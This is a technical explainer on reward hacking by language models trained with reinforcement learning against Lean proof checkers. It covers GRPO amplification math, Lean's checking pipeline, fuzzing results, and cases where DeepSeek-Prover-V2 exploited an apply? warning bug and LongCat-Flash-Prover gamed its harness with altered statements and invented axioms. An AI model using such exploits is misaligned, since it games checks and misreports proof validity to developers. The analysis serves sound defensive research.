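Here R is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they differ.

Suppose one attempt out of G gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The average is 1/G. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), which comes to √(G − 1)/G. The advantage of the one success is then

A = (1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = (G − 1)/√(G − 1) = √(G − 1)

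For G = 16, this is √15, or about 3.9. Each of the 15 failures gets an advantage of about −0.26. If eight of the 16 attempts had succeeded, each success would have gotten an advantage of 1, and if 15 had succeeded, about 0.26. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the general rule that when successes are rare, GRPO reinforces them more strongly than it penalizes failures. This is useful when the rare success is a clever proof, but GRPO reinforces a rare exploit just as strongly.

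The boost is smaller than it looks, because training averages over the whole group. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the group's total update is proportional to σ. σ is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for eight, so a group with a single exploit moves the model about half as far as an evenly split group.

Larger groups still reinforce rare exploits more on average. If the model can't otherwise solve the problem, the chance that a group contains the exploit is about G × p, and the update that follows is proportional to √(G − 1)/G, so the average update is roughly proportional to p√(G − 1). Going from 16 attempts to 64 roughly doubles it, although each problem then takes four times as much computing. Deng and colleagues varied the group size over this range and found that larger groups can make exploitation start earlier. They suggest that more attempts make the model more likely to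 discover the exploit.

### Groups that teach nothing

If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, R equals μ for all of them, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens whether all the attempts passed or all of them failed. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be wasted this way on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems.

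This gives some protection on theorems that the model can already prove. Suppose it proves a theorem honestly 95% of the time, and an exploit appears in one of 16 attempts. There is a 46% chance that the other 15 all succeed, in which case the exploit gets no reinforcement. If one of them fails, the exploit gets an advantage of 0.26, the same as each honest proof.

With theorems that the model never proves, by contrast, every group of attempts fails and provides no training signal until an exploit appears. The exploit then gets the largest possible advantage. *DAPO* (2025), a training method, sharpens this contrast by discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. For an impossible theorem, it would discard the groups containing only honest failures and keep the one with the exploit.

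Developers can avoid this by leaving out theorems that the model never proves. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes a filter that selects training problems with a pass rate above zero and below one, and Ji and colleagues' selection has the same effect. They did this to avoid wasted groups, but it also removes the problems on which an exploit competes with the fewest valid proofs. The filter can fail if the model already produces the exploit, because a false statement may then have a pass rate above zero.

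### How fast the exploit takes over

A simplified model gives a feel for the speed. Suppose the model has two habits, using the exploit and attempting an honest proof. Let r_e be the average reward for the exploit and r_h the average reward for an honest attempt, which is just the honest success rate. Each update multiplies the odds of exploit against honest attempt by

exp(η(r_e − r_h))

where η sets the size of the update. Take η = 0.5, an exploit that always works (r_e = 1) and starting odds of one in a million. To reach parity, where the model uses the exploit half the time, the odds have to grow by a factor of a million. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so this takes 13.8 / (0.5 × (1 − r_h)) updates.

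| Honest success rate | Growth in the odds per update | Updates to parity from odds of 10⁻⁶ | Updates to parity from odds of 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 28 | 56 |
| 30% | 42% | 40 | 79 |
| 95% | 2.5% | 553 | 1,106 |
| 100% | none | never | never |

A model that is already good at honest proofs gains much less from the exploit, so the exploit reaches parity after about 550 updates when honest proofs succeed 95% of the time, compared with about 40 when they succeed 30% of the time. Making the exploit a million times rarer multiplies the time needed to discover it by a million but only doubles the time it takes to spread.

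The takeover also looks sudden. At a 30% success rate, the exploit makes up less than 1% of attempts for about 26 updates, when it is easy to miss, and then grows from 1% to 99% over about the next 26. A fault in the scoring code produced a similar surge in LongCat-Flash-Prover's training pass rate around the 80th step.

### What the simplified model leaves out

The model keeps the success rate of honest proving fixed, but training also raises that rate. If it climbs steadily from 30% to 100% in fewer than 79 updates, the exploit never becomes as common as honest proving.

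The count of 40 updates also depends on every update reinforcing the exploit, even when the exploit is too rare to appear. Deng and colleagues' runs averaged about 257 attempts per update, so an exploit with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would appear about once in 3,900 updates. The other updates would not reinforce it, so the count is too low for the early stages. The assumption is more realistic once the exploit accounts for about one attempt in 250, which leaves 16 updates to parity.

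Rad and colleagues derive a law for GRPO that does take this into account. If only the exploit earns reward, its share q grows at a rate of η(q(1 − q))^(3/2). With η = 0.5, going from a share of 10⁻⁶ to one half takes about 4,000 updates instead of 28, and starting from 10⁻¹² takes about 4 million instead of 56. The η in their equation isn't quite the same quantity, so the exact numbers aren't comparable, but under this law rarity slows amplification a great deal. GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage, which only partly makes up for how seldom the model produces them.

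Treating all honest attempts as one habit is another simplification, because training can also favor honest attempts that succeed over those that fail. Li and colleagues start from the known result that when updates multiply each answer's probability according to its reward, two answers to the same problem with the same reward keep the same odds against each other. An accepted exploit and an accepted honest proof both earn 1. So if training could adjust every answer to every theorem separately, it would eliminate the failed attempts and leave the exploit about as rare as before. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time and the exploit starts at odds of one in a million, it would end up as roughly three in a million of the accepted proofs. Under that assumption, the exploit could take over only on theorems that the model has no honest way to prove.

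Real training also limits how much an update can change the model. Ji and colleagues used a form of clipping that stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by 28%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that DAPO raised the upper limit to encourage exploration by letting the probabilities of unlikely tokens grow faster. The limit applies to each token separately, so the probability of a whole proof can grow by much more. If ten unlikely tokens each become 28% more likely, a proof that needs all ten becomes nearly 12 times as likely. Some developers also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which holds back both exploits and legitimate improvements.

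### An exploit that works on every theorem

A language model uses the same network for every theorem, so what it learns from one carries over to others. This makes a proof of False especially useful. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, the model can write the same proof of False each time and add a line that derives the theorem from it. This method works for easy theorems, famous open problems and false statements, whereas a legitimate proof has to be different for almost every theorem.

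Most simulator glitches are much narrower than a proof of False, which can be used to prove any theorem. Box surfing helped a seeker only when there was a box to ride and a ramp for climbing onto it. Suppose a model proves 40% of the 10,000 theorems in its training set. A bug that works on 1% of the theorems can add about 60 successes, while a proof of False can add 6,000. The model can also discover the proof of False while working on any of the theorems, and every success with it reinforces the same few lines of text.

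A simulator glitch can increase an agent's reward more than a proof checker bug can. The Q*bert bug yielded about 40 times the previous record score, while a proof can't score more than 1, so a proof of False adds no reward on theorems that the model already proves every time.

To test the effect of breadth, Li and colleagues trained a network with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits, using 64 problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of mistakes in the checker the same. At the start, about 13% of the network's rewarded answers were wrong.

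With GRPO and groups of eight, that share fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, but rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. It neither rose nor fell when the answer worked on about 27% of the problems. Li and colleagues explain that each problem where a wrong answer works pushes the network toward it, and each problem where it fails pushes the network away. When they gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that nothing could carry over, the number of problems a wrong answer worked on no longer made a difference.

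The size of the effect depended on the settings. In the main setup, which used a different training method, the universal wrong answer ended on average at about its starting rate, with the ten runs ranging from 2% to 56%. With steps three times as large, it spread in all ten runs. The researchers had put the wrong answers into the network's earlier training data, so the experiment studied how training amplifies an exploit, not how it discovers one.

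Deng and colleagues saw exploits spread between problems in larger models. In one of their setups, the instructions mentioned a function that would test the model's program but didn't show it. A model could write its own version of the function, and the harness would run that version and give full reward if it passed. In another setup, the model could see a few example tests and earn full reward by passing only those. Many of the programs that did so were wrong attempts at a solution. Programs with hardcoded expected outputs were much rarer at first but came to dominate. This fits the idea that the number of problems an exploit works on matters more than how often it appears at first, because a particular wrong algorithm suits one problem, while copying out the expected answers works on any problem with visible tests.

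Deng and colleagues define takeover as the first step at which half of the attempts are exploits. The starting rate of exploitation didn't determine how soon this happened. Some models that exploited more at the start took longer to reach takeover, and the timing varied between repeated runs with identical settings. The order of the problems also mattered. Starting with easy problems tended to bring takeover forward, possibly because the hard ones then came together at the end, when honest solutions were too rare to compete with exploits. The researchers built a simulator of the training process to look for better orderings, and the four they chose delayed takeover by 97% on average compared with four standard ones.

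If a model comes to use a proof of False on every theorem, GRPO can't correct it. Every attempt passes, so the rewards within each group are identical, every advantage is zero and the model stops changing. DAPO fills its batch only with groups that contain both passes and failures, so it would keep sampling and never fill the batch.

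## What a generated proof must pass through before it reaches the kernel

How likely a model is to produce an exploit depends partly on the stages between the text it writes and the kernel. Here is the even-number theorem as a model might submit it to Lean:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
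  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Here `∃ k, a = 2 * k` means that a is even. The two `obtain` lines unpack the assumptions to get k and m, where a = 2k and b = 2m. The last line gives k + m as half of a + b, then proves this by substituting for a and b and applying the distributive law, which Lean calls `Nat.mul_add`.

### From text to proof term

Lean processes a file one command at a time, and each command can change how Lean reads the next, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*. The parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. It rejects a missing bracket but doesn't check arithmetic, so it would accept k + m + 7 in the last line. Users can also add their own notation partway through a file. A parser fault or deliberately changed notation can therefore give a theorem a different meaning from the one a reader sees, but it can't make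 the kernel accept a false statement.

The elaborator runs the tactics and fills in what the text leaves out, such as the type of 2, which is a natural number here and not an integer. Lean catches most ordinary mistakes at this stage. If the model had written k * m instead of k + m, there would have been no sum for the distributive law to expand, and Lean would have reported an error.

If the tactics succeed, they produce the proof term, which spells out every substitution. In large projects, this makes the proof much longer. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) examines Flyspeck, a formal proof of the densest way to stack spheres, written mostly for the proof assistant HOL Light. HOL Light expanded the main text's roughly 450,000 lines of proof script into about 1.3 billion basic steps, or about 2,500 per line excluding steps that belong to the standard libraries.

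The front end contains many times more code than the kernel, and libraries can add more. A fault there matters mainly when it changes what the kernel receives. The kernel may receive a statement the user didn't intend, or nothing at all, as happened with DeepSeek's invalid proofs.

### From kernel to reward

Lean's kernel is several thousand lines of C++. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that it first checks that the name `sum_even` is not already taken and that the statement is well formed and has no loose variables. Then it works out what the proof term proves and compares the result with the statement. The two don't have to be identical, because the kernel can compute and treats 2 + 2 and 4 as the same number. A proof term with a missing step fails this comparison. The kernel doesn't fill in missing information. It also doesn't check that recursive functions eventually stop, because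 the front end has already translated them into a form that must stop.

After the kernel accepts the theorem, Lean stores it in an .olean file, which other projects can import. Lean's normal routes for adding a theorem all go through the kernel, but a metaprogram can bypass them and add a theorem that the kernel hasn't checked. lean4checker guards against this by reading the stored declarations and running them through the kernel again. However, an .olean file has the same layout as Lean's working memory, including pointers, and lean4checker doesn't check that the layout is valid. Someone who deliberately corrupts the file might still get an invalid proof past it.

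The last stage is the harness, which is often a short script. It must check that the theorem exists, that it is the one the model was asked to prove, and that the proof is complete. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof and records the gap as an axiom. According to The Lean Language Reference, Lean's editor shows check marks beside a proved theorem even if a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. A harness that checks only the final theorem can miss the same gap, so it should also use Lean to list all the axioms the proof depends on.

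Harnesses also differ in what they let the model edit. Reservoir's *lean eval* benchmark keeps the statement and configuration in files that solvers are not supposed to edit, and solvers put their proofs in a separate folder. A harness that accepts a complete file from the model has to check afterwards whether the model changed the statement.

### Exact rules and approximate physics

A physics engine accepts any list of torques for a robot's motors, so it has nothing like a syntax error. The motion it computes is nearly always slightly wrong, and its developers choose a time step that keeps the error small for the movements they expect.

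A kernel checks proof terms against the exact rules of its logic, so accepting an invalid term is always a bug, however strange the term. This makes kernels easier to test than simulators. Two physics engines can approximate the same robot's path slightly differently without either having a bug, but if one kernel accepts a proof term and another rejects it, at least one has departed from the rules. If a kernel accepts a proof of False that uses only the standard axioms, a tester can tell it has a bug without comparing it to another kernel.

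Lean's kernel falls short of an ideal checker in some ways that its developers accept. It may recognize that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to recognize that A equals C, and some specially constructed inputs can make it run forever. The developers say that neither limitation affects soundness. Either one can make a model lose reward for a valid proof, but not gain reward for an invalid one.

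The specification also has gaps, and nested inductive types are the best-known example. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build its values. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested when its definition passes the new type to an existing one, as in a tree defined as a node that holds a list of trees.

Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, read Lean's source code to work out how it handles nested inductive types. The kernel itself translates them into simpler types, though Breitner had thought the front end did this first. For a tree type that contains a list of trees, the kernel makes a private copy of the list type that holds only trees, checks the tree and the copy together by the rules for simpler types, and then puts the ordinary list type back in the results. *The Type Theory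 of Lean*, the standard account of the logic, doesn't cover the rules for nested types, but another forum member pointed to a later dissertation that describes the translation.

Some details of what a checker should accept remain unsettled. The Lean Kernel Arena, which tests Lean proof checkers on a shared set of inputs, has a category for corner cases with no expected outcome. Several of them concern inductive types. The Arena's *Checker "kiota"* shows that kiota, one of these checkers, accepts one nested case from this category and rejects another. Nobody can call either answer a bug until someone settles the rule. The soundness bug that Lean's developers fixed on 28 July 2026 was in the kernel's handling of nested types.

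### Why the number of possible proofs misleads

Suppose a proof is 50 symbols long and each symbol comes from a vocabulary of 1,000. There are 1,000^50, or 10^150, possible strings. Almost none are well typed, which requires every part to fit the parts around it. If an average of 10 symbols could sensibly come next at each point, 10^50 strings would be well typed, or one in 10^100.

Random typing has no realistic chance of producing one, but a language model doesn't type at random. What matters more is how far an exploit is from the proofs that the model normally writes. Take one valid 50-symbol proof and count the strings that differ from it in a few places:

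| Symbols changed | Number of strings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49,950 |
| 2 | about 1.2 billion |
| 3 | about 20 trillion |

The 19 million attempts in Deng and colleagues' experiments would be enough to try every one-symbol change to this proof hundreds of times, but would cover less than 2% of the two-symbol changes and about a millionth of the three-symbol changes. If an exploit resembles something in the model's training data, the model can find it in fewer attempts than it would take by trying changes blindly.

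The count of 10^150 is also misleading because an exploit can usually be written as many different strings. If 10 of the 50 symbols are names that the writer can choose freely, around 10^30 strings contain the same exploit.

Some faults can be reached by a small change to an ordinary proof. Replacing the tactic `decide` with `native_decide`, for example, changes one word but makes the result depend on the correctness of far more code. Triggering the July 2026 bug took a much larger change, because it required a metaprogram that declared an unusual nested type.

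### What fuzzing has found

Software testers have used fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs, to measure how often slightly unusual inputs expose bugs in other exact programs. Completely random text would rarely get past the parser, so the most useful fuzzers use the grammar of the input language to generate their text.

Csmith, a well-known compiler-testing tool, generates random C programs that follow the rules of the language. Testers compile each program in several ways and run the results. If the outputs differ, at least one compilation was wrong. By November 2013, testers had used Csmith to report 481 compiler bugs, according to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019). About 120 were miscompilations, in which the compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. Testers reported more than 150 bugs using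 Yarpgen, a similar tool from Intel, and 38 of those were miscompilations.

SMT solvers are closer to proof checkers. An SMT solver decides whether anything could make a logical formula true, including formulas that involve numbers or strings. To prove a statement, a user checks with the solver that its negation cannot be true. OpFuzz tests solvers by taking existing formulas and swapping one operator for another that works on the same type of data, such as "less than" for "at most". *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a year of using OpFuzz to test Z3 and CVC4, two widely used solvers. The researchers reported 1,092 bugs, and the developers confirmed 819 distinct ones, including 184 soundness bugs. Of the confirmed bugs, 489 appeared in the solvers' default settings.

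OpFuzz is good evidence that small changes to normal inputs can reach serious faults. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) reports 29 critical bugs in seven mature solvers, also found by altering existing inputs.

These figures overstate the danger for a kernel, partly because solvers have to search for answers, which takes far more code than checking a finished proof. The term "soundness bug" is also broader in this field. *Once4All* (2025), which describes another solver fuzzer, counts any case where one solver finds a formula satisfiable and another finds it unsatisfiable. If the wrong answer is "satisfiable", the result is a rejected theorem rather than a false proof.

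A rejection bug can still lead to a false proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes Equifuzz, a fuzzer for commercial tools that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent. Equifuzz generates complicated designs that are equivalent to trivial ones by construction. If a tool reports that the designs differ, its output often includes the wrong value it computed. The testers can then use the tool to try to prove that the design produces this wrong value, and the proof often succeeds. A kernel that miscalculated a product could be exploited in the same way, since it would reject the true equation and accept a false one.

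### What fuzzers miss

A fuzzer finds only the bugs that its generated inputs can trigger. *RVISmith* (2025) reports a one-week test in which Csmith found no bugs in current compilers, while RVISmith, which specializes in instructions that process many numbers at once, found several. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) explains that generators like Csmith follow fixed rules and eventually stop finding new bugs. Its own tool avoids this by starting from real programs. *Once4All* uses a language model to write the generators. A model that writes proofs isn't limited to one generator's rules, so a kernel that has passed testing with a rule-based fuzzer could still have faults that the model's proofs can trigger.

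Fuzzers for type checkers have had mixed results. A type checker checks that the parts of a program fit together, which is also most of what Lean's kernel does with a proof. According to the survey *Compiler Testing* (2018), one project generated random well-typed programs and found many bugs in the main compiler for Haskell, a programming language whose type system has much in common with Lean's. But *Bonsai* (2017) cites a benchmark of type systems in which fuzzers still missed some simple bugs after many hours, because only a tiny set of programs triggered them.

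Few published studies fuzz proof checkers. The closest case is a checker of about 5,000 lines of C for use inside the Linux operating system. Linux lets users load small programs into its core after checking that they are safe. If Linux can't establish that a program is safe, an outside solver can supply a proof for the checker to verify. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (*Keel*, 2026) found 13 bugs while formalizing the checker. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, and for some proof steps it read the premises but accepted the conclusion without checking that it followed from them. Other bugs made it read or write outside its own memory. The researchers could get unsafe programs accepted by forging proofs. They then wrote a replacement, proved it correct in Lean and tested it with 64 million fuzzed proofs.

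Thirteen bugs in 5,000 lines is a lot for a program that only applies exact rules, so being small and exact isn't enough to make a checker safe. But this checker was part of a recent research project, and Lean's kernel has had many more users and reviewers. Carneiro also doubts that ordinary testing is a good way to find a kernel's soundness bugs, since they tend to be in places the developer never thought to test. Deliberate searches by AI systems have done better. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) recounts that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness issues OpenAI had found this way.

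A fuzzer records every crash and disagreement, and most of the bugs counted above did not produce silently wrong results. In reinforcement learning, a crash brings a proof-writing model no reward unless the harness mistakes it for success. But when the model finds a fault that is rewarded, training makes it return to that fault, while a simple fuzzer moves on to the next random input. The fuzzing counts are therefore better evidence about whether faults can be found than about how much training would reinforce their use.

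### Code that runs beside the kernel

The kernel's small size limits what a model can exploit only if the model can't reach anything else. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that just opening a Lean file or building a project can run arbitrary code. A metaprogram that runs this way normally shares a process, and therefore memory, with the kernel.

This is why Lean's developers distinguish between honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes, and its tactics may have bugs, but nobody wrote it to deceive the checker. The developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. On 22 July 2026, they fixed a kernel bug that only a metaprogram in the same process could exploit. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) says that such programs already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted.

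The tactic `native_decide` enlarges the trusted computing base even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Some theorems come down to a calculation, such as the claim that 7,919 is prime. The tactic `decide` can prove them by evaluating a test according to the rules of the logic, and the kernel checks the result, but this is slow. `native_decide` compiles the test into machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. The user then has to trust Lean's compiler, the runtime that supports compiled programs and the software that produces the machine code. Where a library has replaced a function with a faster version, that version also has to match the function's logical definition exactly.

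Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch between a logical definition in Lean and its compiled code, which the security company found with the help of GPT-5.6. When asked for a one-byte piece of text at an extremely large position, the definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. The company combined the two results into a contradiction and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel wasn't at fault, and Lean's list of axioms included the extra one that `native_decide` had added. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem behind the bug in about three hours and the rest of the mismatch within five days.

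Other parts of this wider base have failed too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified compression program exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23 (2026)* reports a toy example in which compiling a checker and then changing its definition made Lean run the outdated version and accept a proof of False.

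That paper also shows why people use `native_decide` anyway. Its main result needed about 478,000 processor-hours, and the researchers ran the checks as compiled code. They also describe another formal proof in which the kernel evaluates every check. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, doesn't accept proofs that use `native_decide`, and a harness can enforce the same policy by rejecting any axiom outside the standard three.

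### How Comparator narrows the target

Comparator keeps the model's code away from the program that makes the decision. For the even-number theorem, the user would write a trusted file with the statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof. The model's file has the same statement and an actual proof. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what any code inside them can do to the rest of the computer.
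2. A separate program, also in the sandbox, exports the stored declarations from each file as plain data.
3. Comparator checks that the theorem has the same statement in both, and that every definition the statement depends on is the same as well.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported declarations from the model's file through the kernel, and through an independent one if the user has asked for that.

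Comparing definitions as well as statements defeats tricks like turning addition into multiplication. Exporting in a separate program protects against corrupted .olean files. In a discussion Rute started about Comparator in October 2025, its developer, Henrik Böving, explained that an attacker who took over the exporter could still only send data to Comparator. If both ran in the same process, the attacker might be able to make Comparator print "accept". Böving put the core checking logic at 176 lines, not counting the kernel and the sandbox.

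After export, metaprograms can no longer run, so a model has to get its exploit through the kernel as a fixed set of declarations. This puts some kernel bugs out of reach, but not all. In notes on a later release, the Lean Language Reference separates bugs that need a metaprogram in the same process from those that "survive the export format".

Comparator also can't check whether the trusted file states what the user intended. The problem is worst when the model has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose a user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and asks for an equivalent statement, expecting "true" or "false". A model can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Comparator will accept the proof that the two are equivalent. Its documentation therefore tells users to have a person or another program check any definition the solver fills in.

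The main obstacle to using Comparator as a source of reward is its speed. Böving timed one check at 20 seconds on a single processor core, or about five and a half hours for 1,000 proofs, and guessed that training would need a second or less. Jannis Limperg, another forum member, pointed out that expensive graphics chips sit idle while training waits for the result. Rute noted that only proofs that Lean has already built need the slow check, and suggested skipping the library's own proofs by treating its theorems as trusted axioms. Böving didn't want the official tool to have a fast mode, because that would make it unclear what passing Comparator meant.

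Rute agreed that the official tool should be the final check, but thought training also needed a fast one. He warned that without one, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end.

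## What models trained against proof checkers have exploited

Language models trained on Lean's verdicts have exploited bugs in its front end and in harnesses to get invalid proofs accepted. In the best-known case, the developers initially mistook the exploit for a mathematical skill.

### Three proofs that never reached the kernel

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a yes-or-no reward. In each round, the model attempted each of 256 theorems 32 times.

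Both models can write a proof straight away or reason in ordinary language first. When they reasoned first, the large model solved 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems and the small one solved 11. But when they wrote proofs straight away, the large model solved 16 and the small one solved 23, including 13 that the large model had never solved. Ren and colleagues discussed this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noticed that the small model often used a library function for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and thought this helped it with counting problems.

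The day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's thread that both of the paper's examples also used the `apply?` tactic and otherwise proved nothing of substance.

`apply?` helps people write proofs by searching the library for theorems that might help with the current goal and listing them. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with a `sorry` so that the user can continue the proof. Lean should then warn that the theorem uses `sorry`, but in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, this warning sometimes did not appear.

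Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the problem to the front end. Lean uses a special kind of `sorry` to mark places where it has already reported an error, and it hides later errors that involve this `sorry` so that one mistake doesn't produce many messages. `apply?` used the special `sorry` without first reporting an error. That alone did little harm, because Lean still warned about the `sorry` at the end.

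The invalid proofs also contained an expression whose universe level (its place in Lean's hierarchy of types) didn't appear in the theorem's statement. The cardinal function, whose use had looked like a skill, caused this problem. Lean treats a universe level missing from the statement as an error and stops work on the theorem before sending it to the kernel. Here the error message contained the special `sorry`, so Lean hid the message. The user saw no error or warning, even though Lean had not accepted the theorem.

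The kernel never checked these proofs because it never received them. A later proof that used one of the "theorems" would have failed, since Lean had no record of it. But Lean's build command reported success, and so did lean4checker, which found nothing to recheck. Trying to list the theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported an error that no theorem by that name existed.

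Lean's front end did not display an error, and DeepSeek's harness counted the proof as accepted because no error appeared. Huajian Xin, a coauthor who had left before the project finished, said on the forum that the previous version's checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should work the same way. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, called the fault a bad user interface bug but not a soundness bug. In Morrison's view, anyone running an AI pipeline is responsible for verifying that the theorem they claim to have proved exists.

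Forum members identified three affected proofs. One, from the MiniF2F benchmark, was supposed to show that n nonnegative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. The other two were the paper's examples, from the 2005 and 2007 Putnam competitions.

DeepSeek's main scores barely changed. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on all 439 MiniF2F solutions DeepSeek had released, and only the one with `apply?` was invalid. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the 49 proofs submitted for that benchmark, and all passed. Two benefited from errors in the formal statements, so the final count was 47. The small model's solutions to 13 extra problems were more doubtful. According to GasStationManager, DeepSeek acknowledges in the revised paper that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and says that the large model's outputs don't show this behavior.

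The MiniF2F proof may be an exception. GasStationManager noticed that the proof was gone from the revised release and that the large model's score in the matching category had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17, which suggests that the large model wrote it. But the original table appears to count it among the proofs collected during an earlier training stage, in which a separate 7-billion-parameter prover did much of the work.

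### How the early explanations fell away

Forum members took about two days to find the cause. They first suspected the REPL, a program that lets scripts send code to Lean and read its output. This was reasonable, because recent REPL bugs had also let wrong proofs through. *Prover Agent* (2025), which describes another proving system, lists a REPL bug and the `apply?` bug as separate ways for invalid proofs to be accepted. It also reports rerunning a competing model to get a reliable baseline.

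Zhu then suspected that the warning had been lost among the suggestions, since `apply?` can print hundreds of lines and a popular code editor displays only the first 500 messages. But Auguste Poiroux found that the REPL passes on every message, and Zhu also got no warning when running Lean 4.9.0 without the REPL. Zhu's shortest example produced only 23 suggestions, far too few to hide the warning.

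While testing one of DeepSeek's proofs in the much newer Lean 4.19.0, Zhu found a second bug, which could make the command for listing a theorem's axioms miss a `sorry`. Rute took this to be the bug that the model had exploited, but Lean 4.9.0 didn't have it.

Accounts differ on which versions of Lean had the `apply?` fault. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, say it affected versions before 4.20.0. Zhu found that the form DeepSeek's model exploited was already gone in 4.13.0, after a change to when Lean checks universe levels. A related form, involving a different kind of declaration, remained until the developers fixed it for 4.20.0.

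### Did the model learn the trick?

On 1 May, Rute wrote that an AI agent had probably found and exploited a bug in Lean to produce the MiniF2F proof. Patrick Massot, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked him to stick to the facts. Massot thought the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which hadn't checked whether the kernel accepted the proof. Rute apologized for being "too sensationalist".

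Rute himself raised the best objection to the idea that the model had learned the trick, which is that it used `apply?` in only one of 439 solutions. "You could solve everything with it," he wrote. Leni Aniva, who develops a tool that connects AI systems to Lean, guessed that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model long enough for it to settle on the trick.

Zhu's diagnosis suggests a better answer. Lean normally warns about a failed `apply?`, so a model that used it everywhere would usually have received no reward. The trick also requires the universe problem. The cardinal function can introduce it, and a model is most likely to try that function when asked about the size of a set. The trick can be made to work on any statement, including False, but to use it elsewhere the model would have had to learn to insert an irrelevant expression.

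Zhu first thought it was a coincidence that the `apply?` fault and the bug in the axiom command appeared in the same proof. He changed his mind when he saw that the small model introduced the cardinal function "completely out of the blue" and that this made the trick work. Xin added that he had never seen `apply?` in the previous model's proofs.

One model often combined two ingredients that had little mathematical purpose and earned reward only together. That pattern is hard to explain as chance, but the model could still have discovered the combination by accident. As Zhu put it, the agent only has to write `apply?` once to find the trick, and training can then reinforce it.

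It's less clear which stage of training was responsible. The small model used the cardinal function when it wrote proofs without reasoning first, and Ren and colleagues trained this mode by expert iteration. In each round, the current model attempts problems that earlier rounds left unsolved, and any proofs that Lean accepts become training examples for the next model. Expert iteration therefore also optimizes for Lean's acceptance, and it concentrates on problems where there are few legitimate proofs to train on instead of an exploit. The reinforcement learning stage, by contrast, used problems that the model could already solve some of the time, and the paper describes it as a way to improve proofs written after reasoning.

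However, the large model also learned from proofs collected by expert iteration, and it apparently didn't pick up the habit. This suggests that the habit came from the small model's own reinforcement learning, which changed the one network it uses for both modes. DeepSeek could largely settle the question by publishing how often the combination appeared at successive points in training.

### A sudden rise at step 80

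Exploits came to make up most of the output of LongCat-Flash-Prover, a 560-billion-parameter model that Meituan released in March 2026. During reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed rose sharply at around the 80th step, and the researchers investigated why.

According to *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the harness checked that Lean could compile the code and that the target theorem was still written correctly. The model could change anything around the theorem, so it could import libraries, change which names were in scope, and add its own definitions and lemmas. This freedom is useful because long proofs often need lemmas, but it also lets a model change what a theorem means without editing its text, as with Rute's redefined plus sign.

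The paper describes several kinds of cheating in general terms. Some proofs no longer matched the meaning or conditions of the original statement, and some relied on axioms the model had made up. A kernel can correctly accept all of these proofs, so the fault was in the harness, which counted them as proofs of the original theorem.

The researchers wrote a program that parses the model's code and compares its structure with the original problem. They added this check to the reward and restarted training from step 80. They then had the exploiting model and the repaired model each attempt 1,024 training problems:

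| Checks applied | Exploiting model (step 100) | Repaired model (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the code | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The code also passes the new structural check | 286 | 499 |

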